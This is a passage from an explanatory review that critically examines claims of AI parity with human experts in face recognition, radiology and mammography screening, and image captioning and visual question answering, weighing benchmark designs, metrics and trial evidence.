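| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 2015 algorithm, 0.68 |

The 2015 algorithm was VGG-Face, whose versions had scored between about 97% and 99% on LFW, but it only matched a typical student on the hard pairs. An LFW score near the human figure was therefore a poor guide to how a system would compare with professionals, and LFW scores were already too high to show much of the progress algorithms made in the next two years.

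The best algorithm's lead over the median examiner was small. With 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, AUC was based on 96 comparisons (12 × 8), so a difference of 0.03 amounts to about three comparisons. A single badly rated pair could account for that. Accuracy also varied widely among people. Some examiners did worse than the median student, and at least one person in every group except the students made no errors. The algorithm did better than 73% of the face specialists, but 35% of the examiners did better than the algorithm. One of the researchers, who worked at the Australian university UNSW, said that the best algorithms were now as accurate as "the very best humans" (UNSW, 2018). The data support the weaker claim of parity with a typical examiner.

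The choice of pairs may have favoured the new algorithms. The researchers selected pairs that algorithms from 2006 had failed on, then narrowed them down using the errors of students and of examiners who had only 30 seconds per pair. The examiners in the new test probably shared some weaknesses with the earlier participants. The neural networks worked differently from the 2006 algorithms, so there was less reason to expect them to fail on the same pairs.

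### One examiner and one algorithm

Phillips and colleagues also combined judgements by averaging them. To combine an examiner with an algorithm, they first rescaled the algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings. One examiner combined with the best algorithm reached a median AUC of 1.0 and did better than two examiners together. Without an algorithm, four examiners or three super-recognisers were needed to reach the same median.

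The algorithm has to be accurate for the combination to help. Combining an examiner with the 2016 algorithm was about as good as combining two examiners, but adding the 2015 algorithm brought no improvement. The researchers concluded that people and machines have different strengths, since averaging helps most when they make different mistakes. A median of 1.0 is the highest possible score, so 20 pairs were too few to show how much better the combination was. According to Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners*, a repost of NIST's press release, examiners did not yet use this method in casework.

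Averaging ten students' ratings raised their median AUC from 0.68 to 0.88, still below that of a typical single examiner. The gain suggests how much pooling may have raised the human score on LFW.

### Masked faces

A newer comparison also favours the machines. Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, tested 61 examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 members of the public on 20 pairs of faces, with one face in each pair masked. The professionals had eight weeks and could answer that the evidence supported neither a match nor a non-match.

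| | Median AUC | Correct | Wrong | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional teams | 0.95 | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Examiners working alone | 0.88 | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Members of the public | 0.65 | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% |

None of the six algorithms was designed for masks, but three scored a perfect 1.0. FaceNet, then a decade old, scored 0.97, and the weakest algorithm equalled the median examiner at 0.88. As a group, the algorithms were not significantly better than the teams or the examiners, but a test with only six algorithms could have missed a real difference.

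This time people alone chose the pairs. Three reviewers discarded the easy ones, and the researchers kept the 20 on which 50 online participants did worst, with an average accuracy of 51%. A test made of items that people find hard tends to favour machines, but this one still shows that machines can succeed where trained people often fail, which LFW could not show.

AUC also does not measure how accurately a system declares matches. A perfect score means some threshold would separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, but a working system must use a threshold chosen in advance, so it may make errors even on pairs it ranks perfectly.

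### Demographic differences and wrongful arrests

A fixed threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests in which software searches a gallery of about 350,000 people for someone who isn't in it, so any match it returns is a false positive. In NIST's examples, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. The gap depends heavily on the software, since NIST also points to rates that stay within three times the figure for East European women.

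Part of the gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches are rare and mostly involve people of the same sex and region, dividing each group's false match rate by its size in the gallery gives a rough rate per comparison. By that estimate, the 200-fold gap for East Asian women shrinks to about 60-fold, while the 19-fold gap for West African women grows to about 50-fold. The original figure understated the gap for West African women because the gallery has so few of them.

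False positives can harm people who have done nothing wrong. NIST gives the example of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The US Federal Trade Commission said the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches, and it banned the company from using face recognition for five years.

For investigations after a crime, NIST considers it appropriate for police to search without a similarity threshold and have a person review the most similar faces. Such a search returns candidates even if the culprit is not in the gallery, and a larger gallery is more likely to include an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit. Police in the United States have arrested innocent people after such searches.

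People often make mistakes when they review a face recognition system's matches. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports results on a test that imitates passport officers reviewing a machine's candidates. Seven super-recognisers averaged 76%, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. Reviewers may also defer to the machine. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) summarises experiments by Fysh and Bindemann in which people made more errors when the screen showed them a wrong answer. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, the examiners rated each pair without seeing the algorithm's score. An officer who starts from the machine's suggestion does not give an independent second opinion, so the combined accuracy of examiners and algorithm in that experiment may not carry over to police work.

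## Medical images: from radiologist-level scores to clinical trials

In November 2017 a Stanford group announced that its software diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists. The claim rested on 420 images and four radiologists, who often disagreed with one another. The evidence on mammograms is now much stronger. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with software found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists did, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial did not test software working alone. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are still in short supply.

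### CheXNet

For *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had labeled the X-rays by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, without anyone looking at the images again. The researchers treated an X-ray as showing pneumonia if the software had given it that label.

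For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience each labelled 420 X-rays. The researchers had no confirmed diagnoses, so they used the radiologists as the reference for one another. In the first version of the paper, they compared each radiologist with the majority vote of the other three. A later version uses the F1 score, averaged over comparisons with the other readers:

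F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of X-rays labeled pneumonia by the reader and in the reference, FP is the number labeled pneumonia only by the reader, and FN is the number labeled pneumonia only in the reference. CheXNet scored 0.435, above the four radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best radiologist's 0.442.

All of these scores are low. If two radiologists each diagnose pneumonia on 50 X-rays and their F1 is 0.387, they agree on only about 19 of them. CheXNet's higher score means it agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another. It could have done so without being better at diagnosis, because a reader who follows the average opinion will usually agree with individual radiologists more than those radiologists agree with one another.

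The publicity was less careful. Stanford's news release, Kubota's *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (2017), does not explain until well into the text that the algorithm agreed with a majority vote more often than individual radiologists did. Andrew Ng, who led the group, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, according to the trade magazine Practical Patient Care.

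### Wrong labels and missing patients

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked the software's labels by looking at 50 X-rays for each finding. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, judged them by a lenient rule, which accepted any plausible label, and by one closer to clinical practice:

| Software's label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, clinical rule | Correct, according to the dataset's creators |
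|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

The creators had measured how accurately the software read reports, using a different collection. But a report can be a poor description of its image. For example, a radiologist who writes only "no change compared to previous" leaves out everything the referring doctor already knows. Of the X-rays labelled emphysema, 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, instead of the lung disease. Of the correctly labelled pneumothorax cases, 80% already had a chest drain, which is the treatment, so a network trained on them may learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

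These errors did not affect the reference for the 420 test images, which radiologists had labelled afresh. They matter more for CheXNet's other claim, the best published results on all 14 findings, because the researchers measured those results against the software's labels. CheXNet's area under the curve (AUC) for emphysema was 0.926. A year later, the same group tested a successor against specialists' labels, and its AUC for emphysema was 0.704, while radiologists reached 0.911. The two networks differed and the second estimate is imprecise, but one would expect such a drop if CheXNet had learned to find air under the skin.

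That follow-up, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues' *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018), had a better design. Three chest specialists set the reference labels, and nine other radiologists were compared with the network. On pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823, a difference that could easily be chance. The radiologists did significantly better on three findings and the network on one. The researchers described the network as performing at radiologist level on 11 findings, counting the one where it did better and the ten with no significant difference. That is generous, because the pneumonia data are consistent with a clear lead for either the radiologists or the network.

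Neither study gave the radiologists the patient's history, earlier X-rays or a side view. The CheXNet paper acknowledges this, cites an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view, and concludes that the test probably underestimated radiologists' performance. The missing history is especially important for pneumonia. Oakden-Rayner notes that pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, three separate labels in the dataset, can rarely be told apart on an X-ray without clinical information. A doctor would normally know whether the patient had a fever and a cough. Some of the radiologists may therefore have disagreed because the image alone did not contain enough information to decide.

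### The same network at other hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested how distribution shift affected its performance, using X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| Trained on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both together | AUC, Indiana |
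|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an apparently excellent AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but on either source alone it did about as well as a network trained only there. The combined score is misleading because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai patient and no NIH patient would therefore do well without any examination of the X-rays. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other X-rays from NIH, so this guess ranks a random pneumonia case above a random other X-ray 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80) and ties them 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that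 Zech and colleagues measured.

The researchers trained a network to identify where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for all but 14 of 30,450 images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in a corner to show left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

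To check that networks exploit such cues, the researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a cue for the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

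The evidence for a general loss of accuracy at new hospitals is weaker. Performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons, and the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. Mount Sinai's labels also counted a case as pneumonia whenever the report mentioned it as a possibility, so some of the apparent errors there may come from a different definition of pneumonia.

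### Mammograms with a known outcome

Breast screening allows a better reference than another radiologist's opinion. Researchers can take old mammograms and look up which women had cancer confirmed by biopsy, soon after the screening or in later years. A retrospective study like this can catch mistakes that every radiologist made at the time.

The best-known example is a 2020 *Nature* paper by Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google, which compared their system's readings of mammograms with radiologists' original decisions. In the United States, the system's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower and its false-negative rate 9.4 points lower. In Britain, where two people read each mammogram, its rates were only 1.2 and 2.7 points lower than the first reader's. In a separate test, the system also had a higher AUC than each of six American radiologists.

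*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tests a newer version of Google's system on a much larger set of 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because they include cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. Among women without cancer, the system correctly cleared 94.3% and the first reader 95.2%. Compared with the first reader, the system raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer and found about two more cancers per 1,000 women screened.

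A second reader could remove some of those false alarms, but could also overrule the system on a real cancer. A retrospective study cannot show how often each would happen, because the radiologists made their decisions without seeing the system's output. When the researchers ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, they found that its scores had shifted and its threshold needed adjusting. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that 88.7% of the imaging studies used to train the system came from one manufacturer's machines.

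*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* tested AI in routine screening in Germany, assigning examinations to the AI group if a radiologist had used the system. Radiologists might use it more often for certain patients or on certain days, so the two groups could differ for reasons other than the AI, a problem that random assignment removes.

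### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram and sent it to one radiologist, or to two if the risk seemed high. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see. The AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

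The main question was how many interval cancers would appear, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They are a good test of safety because a system that saves work by overlooking tumours should produce more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results.

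| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with no higher rate of false positives, and radiologists did 44% less reading, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Reading every mammogram once instead of twice would reduce reading by 50%, so a second radiologist must have looked at only a small minority of them.

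The fall in interval cancers is less certain than the headlines suggested. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference is only 11 cancers, and a rough 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did, but it did not establish that the method prevents interval cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) highlights a 16% reduction in invasive interval cancers, which calls for the same caution because it is based on even fewer cases.

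Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would not have helped them. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these cases, and the trial was not designed to measure deaths.

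MASAI is still far better evidence than a reader study because it measured what happened to patients when radiologists worked with the software. But a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test the software alone. It also did not measure how prolonged use affects radiologists' own skills. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a Polish observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors accustomed to AI assistance found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before they began using AI.

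### Chatbots on difficult cases

Transpara and CheXNet each do one narrow job. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT accept any scan, and patients already upload their own. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 50 difficult cases that an expert could diagnose from a single X-ray, CT or MRI image. Four specialists and four trainees took the same test. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

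| | Score |
|---|---|
| Specialist radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro through the programming interface, November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro on the web, November 2025 | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The two Gemini 3.0 results come from *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, an update three months after the first tests. The claim in its title depends on a doubtful trainee score. The original paper gives the trainees 45% overall, but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. The overall score can't be lower than all three, and weighting them by the number of cases (24, 13 and 13) gives about 56%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3.0 merely matched the trainees at its best setting and still scored below them on the web. The discrepancy is too small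 to overturn the specialists' lead.

The second version of the exam, released in 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answered everything with full confidence and got 60% right would score only 400 of the 2,000 points. The Decoder reports 988.7 points for the radiologists and 758 for the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. So in about a year, most of the gap in diagnosis had closed, and the larger remaining gap was in deciding when to leave a case to someone else.

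Training a model specially for medicine did not solve this. The medical models in the second exam trailed the leading general-purpose models, mainly because they answered nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. But Harrison.ai, which develops medical models, argues in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that general-purpose models lack the dense knowledge radiology needs.

A model can also score high while making little use of the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorts systems by whether their answers depend on the X-ray and finds some that ignore it. It also reports that three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59% on 80 X-rays where a finding was present, so a model scoring 70% would have beaten one of them and lost to the other two.

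Another small test, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), gave seven leading systems 32 real cases, each with a feature chosen to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. *ClinEdge* reports that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. People make that mistake too, and the test has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models are more prone to it than radiologists.

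### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped start the current wave of AI, told a Toronto audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news article by 新智元, concludes that AI still hasn't mastered radiology. Its headline begins "Hinton was wrong" and also announces the first expert-level AI for medical images in general.

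Demand for radiologists rose in the meantime. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, or about 10% after adjusting for the roughly 35% rise in prices.

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

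One explanation is that the machines' tasks were too narrow. CheXNet checked one kind of image for 14 findings, without the patient's history, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality, compare it with earlier scans and advise other doctors. This explanation fits the early years well but is becoming less convincing as general-purpose models approach specialists' accuracy on difficult cases. However, naming a disease from one selected image is still a small part of a radiologist's job.

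Legal liability may also keep radiologists employed. If software clears a scan on its own and misses a tumour, someone has to be held responsible, so a hospital may prefer to pay a doctor to sign the report even when the software is more accurate. A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, which fits this explanation, but ordinary medical caution could also explain it. Comparing countries with different liability rules would be a better test.

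Rising demand can explain why more efficient reading has not meant fewer radiologists. Hospitals with a backlog of scans can use the time that software saves to clear it. In a *Lancet* news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final MASAI paper, suggested that reducing radiologists' reading might shorten patients' waiting times. Rising demand works as an explanation only while it grows at least as fast as productivity.

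The forecast may also have been early. By 2026, AI had cut the reading workload in breast screening by almost half in a randomised trial, and the best chatbots were close to radiologists in accuracy on hard cases. Both results fit Hinton's revised view better than the idea that he was entirely wrong. His advice about training was still a mistake. An American doctor who began the usual five years of radiology training in 2016 finished in 2021, when Hinton's five-year forecast ran out, and entered a job market that was still short of radiologists in 2025.

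## Questions about pictures: from parity announcements to tests that are easy for people

In October 2020 Microsoft announced that its software captioned photographs as well as people do. A year later Alibaba made a similar claim about answering questions on photographs. Both scores measured how closely an answer matched what other people had written, so people lost points for saying the same thing in different words. Researchers have since built tests with one clear answer to each question, often using questions that people find easy but some model had got wrong. In two studies from November 2026 the best models outscored people, though the models still misjudge positions and miscount objects in some simple pictures.

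### Microsoft's captions

Microsoft based its claim on *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for describing objects that the permitted training captions mention rarely or never. Its 15,100 photographs contain nearly 400 kinds of these objects, such as accordions. Systems may also train on a second collection of photographs, which have labels like "accordion" but no captions. A system therefore has to learn the words for these objects from the labels and how to build sentences from the captions.

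Crowd workers wrote 11 captions for each photograph. The researchers picked one at random as the human entry and used the other ten as references. In a pilot study, a worker had called a red panda a brown rodent, so the final instructions gave workers a list of the objects in each photograph, which the contestants' systems do not get.

The main measure is CIDEr, which *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning research, describes as a comparison of weighted word sequences. Software breaks each caption into runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset, so "accordion" counts for more than "on a". It then compares the caption c with each of the m references r:

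CIDEr(c) = average over n = 1 to 4 of [(1/m) × Σ cos(g_n(c), g_n(r))]

Here g_n(c) lists the weights of all the n-word runs in c. The cosine is 0 for two captions that share no runs and 1 for two identical ones. Researchers multiply the result by a constant, so published scores can exceed 100.

The human CIDEr score therefore measures how closely one person's wording resembles that of ten others. If people notice different things in a photograph, or describe the same things in different words, the human score is low however good each caption is. A machine can score higher by producing the most typical caption.

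Hu, Yin and colleagues (2020) reported these results for Microsoft's system in *VIVO*. The table also gives SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships in a caption with those in the reference captions.

| Test photographs | Machine, CIDEr | People, CIDEr | Machine, SPICE | People, SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Only familiar objects | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
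| Familiar and novel objects | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Only novel objects | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |

The machine's 1.3-point lead on CIDEr comes from photographs with familiar objects. People were 11.5 points ahead on photographs where all the objects were novel, the case nocaps was designed to test. The object lists shown to workers may explain part of that gap, since workers who have all just read "accordion" will tend to use the same rare word, which CIDEr weights heavily. On SPICE, people were ahead in every group of photographs.

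The system also had a final stage of training, a kind that usually rewards a model for raising its CIDEr score. This stage raised the system's score on the validation photographs from 85.3 to 88.3, compared with 87.1 for people, so Microsoft probably could not have announced parity without it.

Hu and colleagues claimed only that the system had surpassed the human CIDEr score. Microsoft went further in its announcement, calling the system's captions "more descriptive and accurate" than the ones people had written for the same images. The company added the system to Seeing AI, its app for blind people, and offered it to other developers. In *Apps can now narrate what they see in the world*, a post for developers dated 14 October, boxinli (2020) wrote that the system had achieved human parity on "captioning benchmarks", in the plural.

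### Captions that readers prefer

Researchers already knew that CIDEr could rank people too low. In a 2015 contest on COCO, an older captioning benchmark, human judges preferred the captions written by people, but CIDEr ranked those captions seventh, according to *SPICE* (2016), the paper that introduced the rival measure. As of 2018, Agrawal and colleagues knew of no captioning benchmark other than nocaps where people still beat the best machines on automatic measures.

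*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this happens. One machine's caption for a photograph was "a red fire hydrant spewing water on a street". A second machine's caption was the same except that it used "spraying" instead of "spewing". A person's caption added that the hydrant was busted and that the water was making a rainbow. All three captions are accurate, but only the person's mentions the conspicuous rainbow. The CIDEr scores were 121 for the person's caption, 139 for the first machine's and 205 for the second's. Changing one word raised the score by 66 points, and mentioning the rainbow probably lowered the person's score, because few of the reference captions would have included it in the same words.

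The researchers rated captions for 500 COCO photographs without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each caption from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how much of the important content it covered, averaged the two scores, and took off points for bad or offensive language.

| | Readers' rating, out of 5 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large, the best machine | 4.25 | 141.8 |
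| Up-Down, the weakest machine | 3.88 | 110.7 |

CIDEr scored human captions on par with a machine's, though readers rated the machine's captions far lower. People ranked 250th on the public COCO leaderboard. SPICE was no longer a reliable alternative, since it also scored VinVL-large above people on these photographs.

Four of the researchers rated the captions, using a scheme they had designed, and members of the public might weigh accuracy and detail differently. But a small study on nocaps supports the same conclusion. For *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning* (2022), 24 people judged captions for 60 photographs, including some from a rebuilt successor to Microsoft's system. They rated the human captions higher on all four questions. They took 25% of the successor's captions to be human-written, compared with 53% of the captions that really were. A newer system by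 the same researchers reached 43%, so machines were catching up in people's judgments too, but some time after they had passed humans on CIDEr.

### Alibaba's answers

Alibaba claimed human parity on the Visual Question Answering benchmark (VQA), whose test set has 447,000 questions about 80,000 photographs. A typical question is "What is the cat sitting on?" In *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported that the company's system scored 81.26% and people scored 80.83%.

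Ten people answered each question, and there is no other source of correct answers. The score for an answer depends on how many people gave it:

score = min(number of people who gave the answer / 3, 1)

An answer that three people gave earns full marks. Each person's answer is compared with those of the other nine, so the machine's score is likewise averaged over the ten ways of leaving one person out.

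Suppose seven people say the cat is on a "couch" and three say "sofa". Each person who said "couch" matches six others and gets full marks, while each person who said "sofa" matches only two others and gets 67%. The human average is 90%, although nobody made a mistake. A machine that says "couch" gets 100%. A machine that says "sofa" gets 90%, more than the people who gave the same answer, because its score is averaged over ten comparisons, each leaving out one person. All three "sofa" answers count in seven of those comparisons, and two count in the other three.

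A human score of 80.83% therefore does not mean that people got a fifth of the questions wrong. The results by type of question suggest that wording matters a good deal:

| Type of question | Alibaba's system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 93.55% | 95.48% |
| Number | 72.01% | 81.29% |
| Other | 72.67% | 67.97% |
| All | 81.26% | 80.83% |

People did better on both types of question that leave little choice of wording. The machine's entire lead came from the remaining questions, where synonyms count as different answers. For most questions, the machine picked from a fixed list of 3,129 common answers, so it could learn the usual wording.

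Some of the system's lead over people was probably real. Yan and colleagues sorted 1,000 validation questions by the ability they required. The system scored 68% and people 60% on the 70 questions that called for specialist knowledge, such as the breed of a dog. People did better on the 74 that involved reading text in the picture, scoring 77% to the system's 52%.

Alibaba's entry combined many networks, as Microsoft's speech recogniser and ImageNet system had. It chose each answer by a vote among 46 of them and used separate modules for written text and clocks. The best single network scored 77.61%, about three points below the human score.

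### Humanity's First Exam

By 2024 researchers were writing visual questions that people could answer at a glance but models often got wrong. *BLINK*, by Fu, Hu and colleagues, included questions such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People got about 96% of its questions right, and GPT-4V, then the best model, got about 51%. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* used even simpler images, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The best of the four models it tested got roughly a quarter of the answers wrong.

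*Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers, took this approach further in 2026. The researchers wrote new questions modelled on AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. Some questions use pictures and involve counting objects, following drawn arrows or reading distorted text. Others are text puzzles, such as reversing a string of letters. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple, require no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd.

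They then wrote variants of each question, for example by changing the objects or the layout of a picture, and kept only variants that at least one model had answered wrongly. After several rounds of checking, they had 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and 316 of the questions include an image. Eighteen models each answered every question six times.

For each question, the researchers estimated the probability that a model would be right four times in a row. If c of its six answers were right, this is the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no mistake:

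P(four right) = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With six right answers the probability is 1, and with five it is 5/15, so one wrong answer lowers the score by two thirds. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 | The same, vision groups only |
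|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (last) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The top five models average 86% on the stricter measure, down from 96–98%. A large drop is to be expected, because even a very accurate model will have trouble getting 16 answers in a row right. If GPT-6.2 Astra made its mistakes at random, it would manage this only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It reached 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated in about 11 of the 544 questions, which it got wrong practically every time. It was almost always right on the rest, and it handles close variants of the 11 without difficulty. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall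 came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that changed between tries.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched together on a ring. Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the tested models, sorted the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

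The 73% depends partly on which questions the researchers wrote, since more than half include an image. Varying how long a model reasons before it answers gives better evidence that vision is a separate weakness. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score for 16 right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic groups, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision groups. Longer reasoning can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it does little to help a model that has misread the picture.

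### Choosing questions that models failed

A test made of questions that models failed cannot show whether models or people are better in general. A person and a model might each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but miss different ones. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the model missed, the model scores 0% and the person 100%, although they did equally well on the full set.

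The bias is weaker for a new model that had no part in the selection. It would get about 90 of those 100 questions right if its mistakes were unrelated to the old model's, but it would do as badly as the old model if it had the same weaknesses. Sixteen of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which probably helps explain why the best models score so high. But models clearly share some weaknesses. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 failed the same variant, and hardly any had trouble with the other three.

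The researchers also selected questions in a way that favoured people. Four people tried the original question in each group, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the researchers dropped every group in which fewer than three people answered correctly. People's answers were 80.3% correct before any questions were dropped, and 90.8% correct on the 136 original questions that remained. Removing ambiguous questions accounts for some of the rise, but the rule guaranteed a score of at least 75%, because the researchers scored the same answers they had used to select the questions, so four new people would probably do slightly worse.

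Even so, the best models were more accurate on a single try than the people were. Both kinds of selection worked against the models, so their lead is more convincing than it would be on a neutral set of questions. The people attempted only the original questions, but models scored about the same on these as on the variants.

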